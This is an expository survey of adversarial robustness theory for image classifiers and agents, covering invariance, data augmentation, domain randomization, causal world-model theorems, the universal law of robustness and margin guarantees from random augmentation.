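# Does adversarial robustness require learned invariances? What data augmentation and domain randomization achieve

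## What robustness, invariance and augmentation mean

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "3". Nearly all modern classifiers are neural networks. Training adjusts a network's weights until it labels a large set of examples correctly. Researchers have known since 2013 that such a network can label ordinary pictures very accurately and still mislabel a picture that someone has altered slightly to fool it. The altered picture is called an *adversarial example*. A network is *adversarially robust* if no small change to its input, however carefully chosen, changes its label.

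One view holds that to be robust, a network must learn its *invariances*, the variations that should not affect its output, and that training on randomly varied examples only partly teaches them. This view is hard to test as stated, partly because the literature uses "invariance" for several related but distinct things, as *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) points out.

We can change a handwritten 3 from MNIST, a standard collection of small grey-scale images of digits, in three ways. We can add faint noise chosen pixel by pixel to mislead a classifier, rotate the image by 20 degrees, or repaint 20 pixels so that the 3 becomes a 5, as Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues did in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). A person still reads the first two images as a 3 but reads the third as a 5, so a classifier should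 ignore the noise and the rotation and respond to the repainting.

The size of a change to an image does not determine whether the image still shows the same thing. A small rotation changes pixels all over the image, and Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, note that it can be a large change by the usual measures although it looks minor to a person. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, then changed the original photograph by the same total amount using random noise. The noisy photograph still shows a goldfinch.

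### The perturbation set

To measure robustness at all, researchers have to write down which changes count. The *perturbation set* of an input x, written S(x), contains every altered version that an adversary may use. The most common choice is the *ε-ball*, which contains all inputs within distance ε of the original:

$$B_\varepsilon(x)=\{x' : \lVert x'-x\rVert\le\varepsilon\}$$

The shape of the ball depends on how one measures distance. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 distance is the total length of the change, computed with Pythagoras's theorem over all the pixel values. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, the most common limit is an ℓ∞ change of ε = 8/255. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) uses it too. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers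 (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and the adversary may move each number up or down by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. The faint noise fits inside this ball, but the rotation and the repainting do not, because both turn some pixels from black to white.

*Robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs for which the network answers correctly on every member of the perturbation set. Nobody can check every member of a ball in 3,072 dimensions, so researchers run several strong attacks and count the inputs that the network still gets right. Salvatore and colleagues explain that this figure is an upper bound, because a stronger, undiscovered attack might break more inputs. *Certified robustness* avoids this uncertainty by providing a mathematical guarantee that no member of the set changes the answer.

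All of this assumes, as Tramèr and colleagues state explicitly, that no change inside the ball alters the true label. If ε exceeds the smallest change that turns a 3 into a 5, a network that is robust in the whole ball will label some 5s as 3s, and these errors will raise its robust accuracy.

### Three training objectives

Training minimizes a *loss*, L(θ, x, y), which is large when a network with weights θ gives a low probability to the correct label y of input x. Ordinary training, data augmentation and adversarial training differ in which versions of x enter the loss. In the table, 𝔼 is an average, and t is a random change drawn from a distribution Q.

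| Method | Quantity that training minimizes | Versions of x that enter the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,[L(\theta,x,y)]$ | The original only |
| Data augmentation | $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim Q}\,[L(\theta,t(x),y)]$ | Randomly changed copies |
| Adversarial training | $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,[\max_{x'\in S(x)} L(\theta,x',y)]$ | The worst copy in the perturbation set |

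*Data augmentation* means training on altered copies of examples, each with its original label. In the usual procedure, each training step draws a small batch of examples, applies a new random transformation to each, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the transformed examples. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019) show in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* that this amounts to minimizing the loss averaged over all the transformations. *Adversarial training* replaces the average over transformations with a maximum. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made this formula the centre of their work on robustness in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*.

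Suppose an image has 1,000 equally likely alterations, and the network has a loss of 10 on one of them and 0 on the rest. The average loss is 0.01, and random draws hit the bad alteration about once in a thousand tries. The worst-case loss is 10. If the average loss were exactly zero, the worst-case loss would also be zero, so the two objectives differ in how they treat rare failures, which are what an adversary looks for.

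Mądry and colleagues search for the maximum with *projected gradient descent*. Starting from a random point in the ball, the attack computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives for each pixel the direction (brighter or darker) that raises the loss, and moves every pixel a small step α that way. It then pulls any pixel that has left the ball back to the edge, and repeats:

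$$x^{(k+1)}=\Pi_{S(x)}\big(x^{(k)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{(k)},y)\big)$$

Here Π pulls the image back into the ball. Adversarial training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the image the search found. The search may not find the true maximum, because the loss has many separate peaks inside the ball. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images and found that the final losses were close together, which is good evidence but not proof. Gradient search is unreliable for rotations, so Engstrom and colleagues train on the worst of ten random draws instead.

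In their plain form, augmentation and adversarial training score the network's output for each version of an image only against the label, without comparing outputs between versions. In *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) add a penalty that grows with the difference between the outputs for an image and its altered copy. The penalty works with both random and worst-case copies.

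### Groups and ε-balls

Mathematics already has a definition of invariance for rotations. Rotations form a *group*: two rotations in a row make another rotation, leaving the image alone counts as a rotation, and turning the image back undoes any rotation. The *orbit* of an image is everything the group can turn it into, here the image at every angle. *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) defines a function as invariant if it is constant on each orbit. In *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022) write this as f(gx) = f(x) for every transformation g and every input x. They also define *equivariance*, f(gx) = g f(x), where the output transforms in the same way as the input. For example, if a program draws a box around a dog, the box should turn when the photograph turns.

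Every image belongs to exactly one orbit, so a function can be constant on each orbit and still vary freely between orbits. Yang and colleagues use only small ranges of rotation, since a half-turn would make a 6 into a 9, and assume that the resulting sets still divide the images without overlap. Under that assumption, they prove that any function with the lowest possible worst-case loss is invariant on every set, provided that the functions available to training include all the invariant ones.

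The same reasoning does not work for ε-balls. Two changes of size ε can add up to a change of size 2ε, which lies outside the ball, and neighbouring balls overlap. If a classifier were constant on the 8/255 ball around every possible image, it would give every image the same label, because any image can be turned into any other in 32 steps of at most 8/255 per pixel, and the label could not change at any step. Robustness in an ε-ball can therefore only mean invariance around particular points, namely the actual data, and the classes must be far enough apart for the label to change between them.

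Yang and colleagues explain the difference the same way. In the ℓ∞ examples of earlier theorists, an input does not belong to one definite perturbation set, so a condition required for Yang's result on ordinary accuracy does not hold in general. Chen and colleagues also exclude noise from their theory of augmentation because added noise, unlike rotation, cannot leave the overall distribution of images unchanged.

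### Augmentation in a simulator

Robotics has its own version of augmentation. Trial and error on a real robot is slow and can be dangerous, so engineers often train the controlling network in a simulator. This can save a lot of time. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) cites a project that generated the equivalent of about 6,500 hours of human demonstration in 11 hours. But no simulator matches reality exactly, and a network can come to depend on the differences.

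*Domain randomization* varies a simulator's appearance or physics at random during training so that the trained model works in the real world. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate objects on a table. For each training image, they randomly chose new textures and lights, a slightly different camera position and up to ten stray objects, without aiming for realism. They reasoned that with enough variety in the simulator, the real world might be just one more variation.

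*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) puts the method into a formula. An observation o(x, e) depends on relevant properties x, such as the position of an object, and on irrelevant ones e, such as its texture. Training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_e\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y\mid x,e}\,[\,l(o(x,e),y)\,]$$

where l is the loss. This is the augmentation objective again, with the random change inside the simulator. (For a robot that acts, as opposed to one that only locates things, an average reward to maximize takes the place of the average loss.) Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer*, draw the line between the two methods at the moment of rendering: augmentation alters the finished image, while domain randomization alters the scene or the renderer behind it. Cropping a finished picture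 cannot move a lamp or show the far side of a cup.

In both data augmentation and domain randomization, a person decides beforehand which properties are irrelevant. The simulator used for domain randomization contains a description of how scenes can vary without changing the right answer. The trained network may or may not contain such a description.

### Three readings of the claim

One meaning of "robustness requires learned invariances" is that the network's output must stay the same under every allowed change. This *behavioural invariance* follows from the definition of robustness, because if the answer is correct on every member of S(x), it is the same on every member. Invariance does not imply robustness, however, since a classifier that answers "3" to every input is invariant but useless. The definition also doesn't imply that the network learned its invariance, because a designer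 can build it in.

A stronger definition, *representational invariance*, also requires the network's internal activations to stay the same. Kvinge and colleagues split a network into a feature extractor and a final classifier that works on the features. They prove that invariant features always produce an invariant output, and that the output can be invariant even when the features are not. For example, the features might record a digit's angle while the classifier gives the angle no weight.

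Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, report something similar in practice. They trained 45 small networks on MNIST against three kinds of single-step attack at five strengths, and three more without any attack. They then compressed the activations of the last hidden layer to three dimensions and measured how far attacks moved them. At the higher strengths, the networks that lost the least accuracy under the attack they had trained on were also the ones whose activations moved furthest.

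That finding is weaker than it sounds, because the tests were not equally hard. At the same nominal ε, the attack in question lowered an undefended network's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, while another of the three attacks lowered it by 23.2. Under one common attack at the greatest strength tested, the undefended network lost 85.6 points, the network that had appeared to do best lost 72.1, and the network trained on that attack lost 32.6. The displacements fell in the same order, from 0.414 to 0.300 to 0.206. No adversarially trained network showed more displacement than an undefended one in any of the comparisons. Robustness is therefore loosely associated with stable features in these small networks, but Ismalej and colleagues did not test larger networks or stronger attacks.

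The most demanding reading is that the network must contain a *model of variation*, a component that specifies or generates the ways an input can change without changing its label. Given an image of a 3, such a component could produce slanted, thicker and fainter 3s.

Neither of these stronger claims follows from the definition of robustness, as a toy case shows. Suppose a classifier stores one example from each of two classes and gives every new input the label of the nearer one. If the two examples are more than 2ε apart, the classifier is robust in the ε-ball around each. Yet its internal quantities, the two distances, change as the input moves, and no part of it describes the permitted changes. Its robustness comes entirely from the distance between the classes. Photographs are not two isolated points, and it is an open question whether a classifier can be robust on them without internal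 invariance or a description of the permitted changes.

Salvatore and colleagues consider the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, while the set of natural photographs of the class has roughly 10 to 20 dimensions. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets had higher robust accuracy. They conclude that networks will not be robust until this dimension falls to the human level. Even the most robust networks they examined remain far above it.

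Their claim is about outputs over the whole space of possible images, so it goes well beyond invariance around the data, but it doesn't require the network to contain a model of variation. The evidence is a correlation and a simplified geometric model. Robustness does not logically require a match in dimension, because the two-example classifier assigns half of the entire space to each class and is still robust at both of its data points. Networks that classify photographs may nevertheless need such a match in practice.

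## Arguments that robustness requires knowing which changes matter

### The chaining argument

As explained earlier, at most 32 ℓ∞ steps of 8/255 join any two images, so a classifier whose label never changed within a step would give every image the same label. Any classifier that uses at least two labels must therefore give different labels to some pairs of nearly identical images. Such a pair lies on every straight line between a photograph labeled "cat" and one labeled "dog". Training can't remove these pairs, but it can move them away from photographs. An image halfway between a cat and a dog, for example, looks like a double exposure and has no correct label. A useful robust classifier must therefore change its label in the gaps between classes.

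Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the gaps between differently labeled images in four collections. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the two closest training images with different labels in CIFAR-10 are 0.212 apart in ℓ∞ distance, about seven times 8/255. The gap was narrowest in SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, at 0.094, or three times 8/255, after they excluded three duplicate or very noisy examples out of 73,257. Even in SVHN, balls of radius 8/255 around each image leave room for a boundary between classes.

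They also proved that such gaps are enough for a robust classifier to exist. Suppose any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart, and label each input with the class that contains the image closest to it. This rule uses no list of harmless changes. A cat photograph moved by less than r is still less than r from the original and more than r from every dog photograph, so its label stays "cat".

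The rule does, however, use the set of all possible cat photographs, including those nobody has taken. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues note that this distinguishes it from an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier, which has only a finite sample. Let a be the distance from a new image to the nearest stored image of its own class, and b the distance to the nearest stored image of any other class. An adversary with budget ε can raise a by ε and lower b by ε, so the label is certainly safe only if b − a > 2ε. In CIFAR-10, the smallest b for any test image is 0.220. At a budget of 8/255, that image needs a stored neighbour of its own class within about 0.157. The measured gaps between classes don't guarantee one, because images of the same class can be far apart. For example, a black cat and a white cat in the same pose differ by nearly the full range of pixel values at many pixels.

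Trained networks have a similar problem. With the three most robust training methods that Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues tested, networks were much more accurate on training images than on new ones, with and without attacks. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalize, and stresses the amount of training data. The gaps between classes make robustness possible, but a learner still has to work out from a limited sample which unseen images belong to the same class.

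### A distance that already contains the answer

A better measure of distance would solve the problem of the two cats by placing them close together. For Tramèr and colleagues, an ideal distance is *aligned* with human labels, meaning that for every input, all inputs with the same label are nearer than all inputs with a different label. They state in Lemma 4 that building such a distance is as hard as building a classifier that always agrees with people.

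The proof converts an aligned distance into a perfect classifier and vice versa. With an aligned distance for handwritten digits, ten stored images, one of each digit, are enough for a nearest-neighbour rule to label every new image correctly, because a new 3, for example, is nearer to the stored 3 than to any other stored digit. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance if we define the distance between two images as 0 when the classifier gives them the same label and 1 when it doesn't.

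Ordinary pixel distances are not aligned, so Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no single ε can be right. Let ε\*(x) be the size of the smallest change that turns x into a member of another class. With a misaligned distance, a slightly rotated copy of x, for example, can be further from x than ε\*(x) and still have the same label. A classifier that is robust only up to ε\*(x) may get the copy wrong. Raising ε to cover the copy brings back the problem of 5s labelled as 3s, which Tramèr and colleagues went on to demonstrate with human labellers.

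The second half of the lemma counts against reading it as a proof that robust systems must understand variation. The 0-or-1 distance comes from the classifier's labels and contains no account of how digits vary. A system that labeled every digit correctly would supply an aligned distance even if it could not describe or draw a single harmless change. The lemma does show that finding the right distance first won't make classification easy, because that distance is itself hard to find.

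For robustness in a small ball around stored images, nearest-neighbour classifiers are a counterexample to the claim that robustness requires learned invariance, as the earlier toy case of a classifier with two stored examples showed.

To handle new images, a classifier needs information about which changes matter, either from its stored examples or from the way it compares images. Suppose the task includes digits tilted by up to 20 degrees. One designer could store every training digit at many angles. Another could store each digit once and rotate one image to match the other as closely as possible before measuring the distance between them. Only the second classifier has anything like a model of variation, which its designer wrote by hand as part of the distance measure. Both classifiers may still fail on thicker pen strokes, which neither the stored examples nor the rotation rule covers.

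Nearest-neighbour classifiers refute the strong claim that robustness always needs a learned model of variation. They don't refute the weaker claim that, to be robust on unseen inputs, a system needs information about which inputs belong together, whether in its examples, its distance function or its weights.

### Recovering a causal model from decisions

Richens and Everitt (2024) come closer to the strong claim in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, with a theorem about agents that do well when their environment changes. Their result is more precise than the "good regulator theorem", which Conant and Ashby published in 1970. Richens and Everitt point out that the older theorem proves only that some optimal controller is a deterministic, possibly trivial, function of the system's state, although people often read it as a proof that any good controller of a system must have a model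 of that system.

They describe the environment as a *causal Bayesian network*, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, with tables giving the probability of each variable's values for every setting of its direct causes. The agent observes some of the variables, makes one decision, and receives a score, the *utility*. A *local intervention* changes the environment by remapping one variable's values regardless of the others' values. It might fix the variable at a constant, move an object in an image by a set amount, or swap true and false. A *mixture* applies one of several such interventions at random, with stated probabilities. An agent's *regret* is the amount by which its average score falls short of the best possible.

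Their three theorems are as follows:

- **Theorem 1.** For almost all such environments, the best policies under every mixture of local interventions determine the whole causal diagram and all its probabilities, for every variable that influences the utility.
- **Theorem 2.** If the agent's regret is at most δ under every mixture, the same method recovers an approximate model. Its errors grow in proportion to δ while δ is small, and weak causal links may be missing.
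- **Theorem 3.** Anyone who has the causal model can work out the best policy under any such change, and small errors in the model cost only a proportionally small regret.

The first two theorems rest on two main assumptions. The decision must not affect the variables that determine the utility, which holds for labelling a photograph but not for driving a car. The best policy must depend on how the environment behaves. Recovering the model also requires knowing the utility function. "Almost all" excludes finely balanced environments, for example one where a variable changes the spread of outcomes but never their average, and so never affects the best decision.

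Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents*, work through a small case that shows how the recovery goes. Two variables, X and Y, each take the value 0 or 1. When X is 0, Y is 0 with probability 0.7, but the investigator doesn't know this number. The agent must choose D, also 0 or 1. (The paper gives the utility as "D AND Y", but its numbers fit an agent that scores a point whenever D equals Y.)

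The investigator can only describe a change to the agent and see what it decides. If someone sets X to 0, the agent picks D = 0, since Y will probably be 0. If someone sets Y to 1, it picks D = 1. Now the investigator mixes the two, setting X to 0 with probability q and Y to 1 otherwise. Y then equals 0 with probability 0.7q, so D = 0 is the better choice when 0.7q is more than one half. The agent switches at q = 5/7. Knowing only the switching point, the investigator can solve for the hidden probability:

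$$P(Y=0\mid X=0)=\frac{1}{2q}=\frac{1}{2\times 5/7}=0.7$$

The same procedure with X set to 1 gives a probability of 0.1 that Y is 0. The two probabilities differ, so X affects Y, and the diagram needs an arrow from X to Y. In larger diagrams, the investigator starts with the variables that feed directly into the utility and works back through their causes.

This example also shows why the error grows with regret. Near q = 5/7 the two decisions score almost the same, so a slightly imperfect agent can switch a little early or late. If its regret is at most 0.02, the switch can fall anywhere between q = 0.700 and q = 0.729, and the recovered probability lies between 0.686 and 0.714. Doubling the permitted regret roughly doubles that range.

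### What the causal theorems demand of an agent

Richens and Everitt's strong conclusion depends on a strong premise, that the agent has low regret under mixtures of interventions on *all* the environment's variables, including ones it never observes. They list translated objects, noisy inputs and adversarial robustness as examples of shifts, but a classifier that is robust in an ε-ball handles only a tiny part of the shifts this premise covers. They expect agents that are robust to fewer shifts to reveal some causal knowledge, though less than the full causal model.

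Robustness within an ε-ball may require no causal knowledge. The recovery method gets all its information from the points at which the best decision switches, but inside an ε-ball the correct label is assumed never to change. A classifier that gives the true label on every member of the ball is optimal under every mixture of changes within it, so there is no switch to find. Ceriscioli and Mohan note more generally that where shifts never alter the best policy, an agent that is optimal before a shift stays optimal after it and needs no causal model. The theorems concern responding correctly to changes that matter, which is a different ability from ignoring changes that don't.

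The agent in the theorems is also told which shift has occurred, so it may use a separate policy for each one. A robust classifier is one fixed function that must work without being told which attack it faces. Richens and Everitt reply that known shifts are easier to handle than unknown ones, so any knowledge needed for the easier task is also needed for the harder one. An agent that does well without being told the shift would do just as well if told, because it could ignore the information.

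That reply is valid, but it covers only agents that achieve low regret without the information, and often no agent can. In the example above, the agent observes neither X nor Y, so it can't choose 0 in one case and 1 in the other unless someone tells it about the intervention. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the AI alignment discussion site Alignment Forum, compares telling the agent in this way to giving it a sense organ that sits outside the world.

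In practice, an agent usually has to infer what has changed. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) describes a planner that does this by keeping a joint estimate of the current state and the shift, which it updates after each observation. Because the planner is given its causal model at the outset, the paper explains how to use such a model but not whether a planner needs one. The planner relies on repeated observations, as do robot policies that adapt to unfamiliar physics, whereas a classifier that labels a single photograph has far less information from which to infer a shift.

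The word "contain" is also open to dispute. Richens and Everitt call the agent's policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that anyone with the policy can answer every question they could answer with the model. The Alignment Forum post objects that having a world model is a claim about an agent's internal structure, which a method for reconstructing one from behaviour can't establish. It compares this to a theorem in economics that lets an observer deduce a utility function from a person's consistent bets, although the person may never have calculated any utilities.

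The two-variable example supports the objection. A table could list the best decision for each value of q in steps of 0.001, with D = 1 up to 0.714 and D = 0 from 0.715. An investigator could recover the probability 0.7 from it to within about 0.001, yet the table contains neither that probability nor an arrow from X to Y. In an environment with many variables, such a table would be impossibly large, so a real agent would have to compress it, and a causal model is an efficient way to do that. This is a reasonable argument for expecting a capable agent to have an internal model, but it relies on the limits of memory and is not part of the theorems.

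### Agents whose actions change the world

Richens and Everitt assume that an agent's decisions do not affect its environment, which excludes most of robotics. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) drop this assumption in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. They prove that a robust agent must still have learned the causal model when its actions affect its surroundings, as when a factory robot moves tools and reshapes products. The method for recovering that model in their shorter paper on the subject needs more starting information, including which variables the decision directly affects, and assumes perfectly optimal policies.

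Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, drop the shifts altogether and ask the agent to achieve many different goals in one unchanging environment. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the agent sees the state it is in. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent on every goal. The world model in question is the table of transition probabilities: the chance P that an action taken in one state leads to another given state. The theorem says that the policy alone determines an estimate P̂ with

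$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof again relies on finding where the agent's choice switches. Suppose a robot's grasp succeeds with a fixed probability of 0.3, unknown to the investigator. The investigator offers the robot two ways to win: at most k of its next 100 grasps succeed, or more than k do. The robot must commit to one with its first action. A competent robot bets on more than 10 successes if k is 10, and on at most 50 if k is 50. It switches its bet when k is close to 30, so the investigator estimates the probability as 0.3. For a transition with this probability and an agent with δ = 0.1, the theorem's bound on the error is about 0.07 for goals of depth 100 and 0.007 for goals of depth 10,000.

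*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that choose at random. For random agents, δ must be below one half, because an agent that tosses a fair coin in the bets above wins at least half as often as the best agent, and its choices reveal nothing. Below that limit, an agent can't avoid learning about its environment by randomizing.

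None of this applies to an image classifier, which doesn't pursue a sequence of goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent cares only about the very next state, its policy places no useful bound on any transition probability, even when the policy is optimal. The agent's choices show which action is more likely to work, but not how likely. The need for a world model in this theorem comes from long, varied tasks, so the theorem may apply to a robot that must carry out many instructions but not to a network that must ignore faint noise.

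### The universal law of robustness

A separate line of theory links robustness to the size of a network. Classically, a model with n adjustable numbers, or parameters, can fit n data points, but modern networks have far more parameters than that. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, explain part of the excess by showing that fitting the data smoothly requires many more parameters than just fitting it.

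They measure smoothness with the *Lipschitz constant* L, the greatest amount by which a function's output changes per unit of change in its input. A small L gives robustness directly. If a function outputs +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and its sign decides the label, an adversary must move a cat image by at least 1/L to change the answer. For n examples with d dimensions each, and a model with p parameters, the law states that

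$$L\gtrsim\frac{\tau}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here σ² measures the noise in the labels, the part of them that the inputs cannot predict, and τ is the amount by which the model's training error falls below that noise level. If p is about equal to n, then L must be of order √d, which is large for images. To keep L constant, the model needs about nd parameters, d times as many as for a mere fit.

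To see why the law holds, suppose the labels are coin flips, +1 or −1, and we choose one function before seeing any data. For many high-dimensional distributions, a smooth function takes nearly the same value on nearly all inputs, which Bubeck and Sellke call *isoperimetry*. The function can't be near +1 on a large share of inputs and near −1 on another large share, so at least one of these values has a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²). The chance of matching all n coin flips is then at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly eᵖ distinguishable functions. For one of them to fit the labels, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges into the law.

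Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with results from robust training on MNIST, though they called the comparison highly speculative. MNIST has 60,000 training images, and they guessed that these effectively vary along only 15 to 150 dimensions. Under the law, a robust network would then need 1 to 10 million parameters. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, Bubeck and Sellke predicted that a robust network would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. The robustly trained networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion.

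The law might seem to support the claim that a robust network has to learn more about its data, since it needs so many more parameters. But Bubeck and Sellke themselves give a construction that reaches the bound and learns nothing of the kind. Store all n training inputs with their labels. Around each input, place a smooth bump that has the height of the label at its centre and falls to zero at distance 1:

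$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(\lVert x-x_i\rVert)\,y_i$$

Random points in high dimensions lie far apart, so the bumps don't interfere with one another. Storing n examples takes n(d + 1) parameters, d for each input and one for its label. The function fits every label exactly, including the wrong ones, and its Lipschitz constant stays bounded as d grows. It outputs zero far from the training data. Like the nearest-neighbour memory, it has as many parameters as the law requires but no information about which changes preserve a label. The law therefore sets a minimum on how much a model must be able to store, but doesn't determine what it stores.

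The role of noise supports the same conclusion. Without noise, a small model might happen to contain a smooth function that labels everything correctly, and no lower bound on size would hold. The extra parameters are needed to fit labels that the inputs can't explain. Bubeck and Sellke note that a learner could avoid the law's size requirement by stopping training once it reaches the noise level. The law therefore allows a small, smooth model that captures the real pattern without fitting the mislabelled examples.

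The law relates training error to the steepest slope anywhere in the input space. That slope may lie in a region where no photograph ever falls, so the law also does not measure robust accuracy. It applies to ℓ2 distance and to numerical outputs, although Bubeck and Sellke believe a version holds for ℓ∞. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) describes a counterpart for classifiers by von Berg and colleagues (2026), which limits the average distance from an input to the decision boundary using the same three quantities n, d and p.

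Later work has tested how far the law depends on its assumptions. Peter obtains the same dependence on n, d and p for data with heavier tails, for several outputs at once and for examples that depend on one another in sequence. The isoperimetry assumption matters more, because the bound proved without it is weaker. For arbitrary data in a bounded region, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proves a lower bound of order √(n/p), without the factor d, which does not establish that fitting such data smoothly takes d times as many parameters as fitting it at all.

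Size alone does not produce robustness either. Peter cites an analysis by Bombari and colleagues (2023) of two simplified kinds of network. In one kind, training adjusts only the last layer on top of random features, and the network stays non-robust by their measure however many parameters it has. The other kind can reach the smoothness that the law allows once p is about nd.

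## What random variation can guarantee in theory

The theorems so far concern what information a robust system must contain. A more practical question for data augmentation is how well training a network on many random changes protects it against one chosen by an adversary.

### Random noise mostly moves sideways

A linear classifier labels an image by the sign of a weighted sum of its pixel values, w·x + b. The boundary between the labels is flat, so only the component of a change at right angles to the boundary alters the image's distance from it. An adversary moves the image straight towards the boundary, so a change of length r brings it closer by r. A random change of the same length is spread over all d dimensions. The squares of its d components add up to r², so a typical component has size r/√d. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, d is 3,072 and √d is about 55, so random noise of length r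 moves the photograph only about r/55 towards the boundary or away from it.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved the corresponding result about labels. If a flat boundary lies at distance ρ from an image, noise in a random direction typically needs a length on the order of √d·ρ to change the label. An adversary who can combine only m randomly chosen directions needs a change of about √(d/m)·ρ. If m is 1% of the d dimensions, a change of about 10ρ is enough to fool the classifier.

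Neural networks have curved boundaries, but the same formulas hold approximately if the boundary bends little over the distances involved. Fawzi and colleagues tested this on four image networks of the time by restricting an attack to random subspaces with between a hundredth and a quarter of the dimensions. On average, the size of the change needed was within 10% of √(d/m)·ρ.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used this geometry to convert an error rate into a distance. Suppose we add to every pixel an independent Gaussian random number with standard deviation σ, and a linear classifier mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies. Then the nearest error lies at distance

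$$\rho=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of that function. With σ = 0.1, the noise on a CIFAR-10 photograph has a typical length of 5.54. An error rate of 1% gives Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33, so an adversarial example exists at distance 0.23, about 24 times closer than the noisy copies. To push the nearest error out to distance 1, the classifier would have to lower its error rate in the same noise to Φ(−10), or about 8 in 10²⁴. Nobody could find failures that rare by random sampling, let alone train on them.

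The networks that Ford and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet mostly followed this formula. For one photograph of a panda, a network labeled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula predicted a poodle error at distance 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. However, another attack on the same photograph found an error of a different class at distance 0.024, so a noise test can miss the nearest error. An adversarially trained MNIST network did not follow the formula, because it had become more robust to small chosen changes without becoming more accurate in noise.

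Ford and colleagues use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which doesn't require a flat boundary. It implies that if any classifier mislabels a share μ of an image's noisy copies, at least half of all the copies lie within a distance −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This limits the robustness of the noisy copies, but not of the clean original. Training on noise does not easily remove the errors. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of up to σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images.

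### How many random copies guarantee a margin

Rajput, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?*, asked how many altered copies it takes to force a classifier's boundary away from its training examples. They start with two classes that a flat boundary can separate. A boundary's *margin* is its distance from the nearest original example, and γ* is the largest margin that any flat boundary can achieve. Usually many flat boundaries separate the classes, including some that touch an example and so have zero margin. They study α, the smallest margin among all flat boundaries that label both the originals and the added copies correctly.

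By their Theorem 1, d or fewer added points can't guarantee a positive α, so a problem with the dimensions of CIFAR-10 needs at least 3,073. By Theorem 2, d + 1 well-placed points can force every remaining boundary to have the best possible margin, γ*, but placing them requires already knowing the best boundary. Ordinary augmentation instead makes copies near each example, and Theorem 3 shows that it may need at least as many copies as there are examples. In the proof, one class lies along a parabola. If one example has no copy, the parabola's tangent at that example can be a boundary, and it touches the example but none of the copies.

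Theorem 4 deals with random noise of length r. With N copies in total, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\alpha\le r\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N+2\ln(1/\delta)}{d}}$$

For a million copies in 3,072 dimensions and δ = 0.01, the square root is 0.11, so the guaranteed margin is at most about 11% of the noise length. To guarantee a margin of half the noise length, the square root must reach 0.5, which takes more than 10¹⁶⁴ copies.

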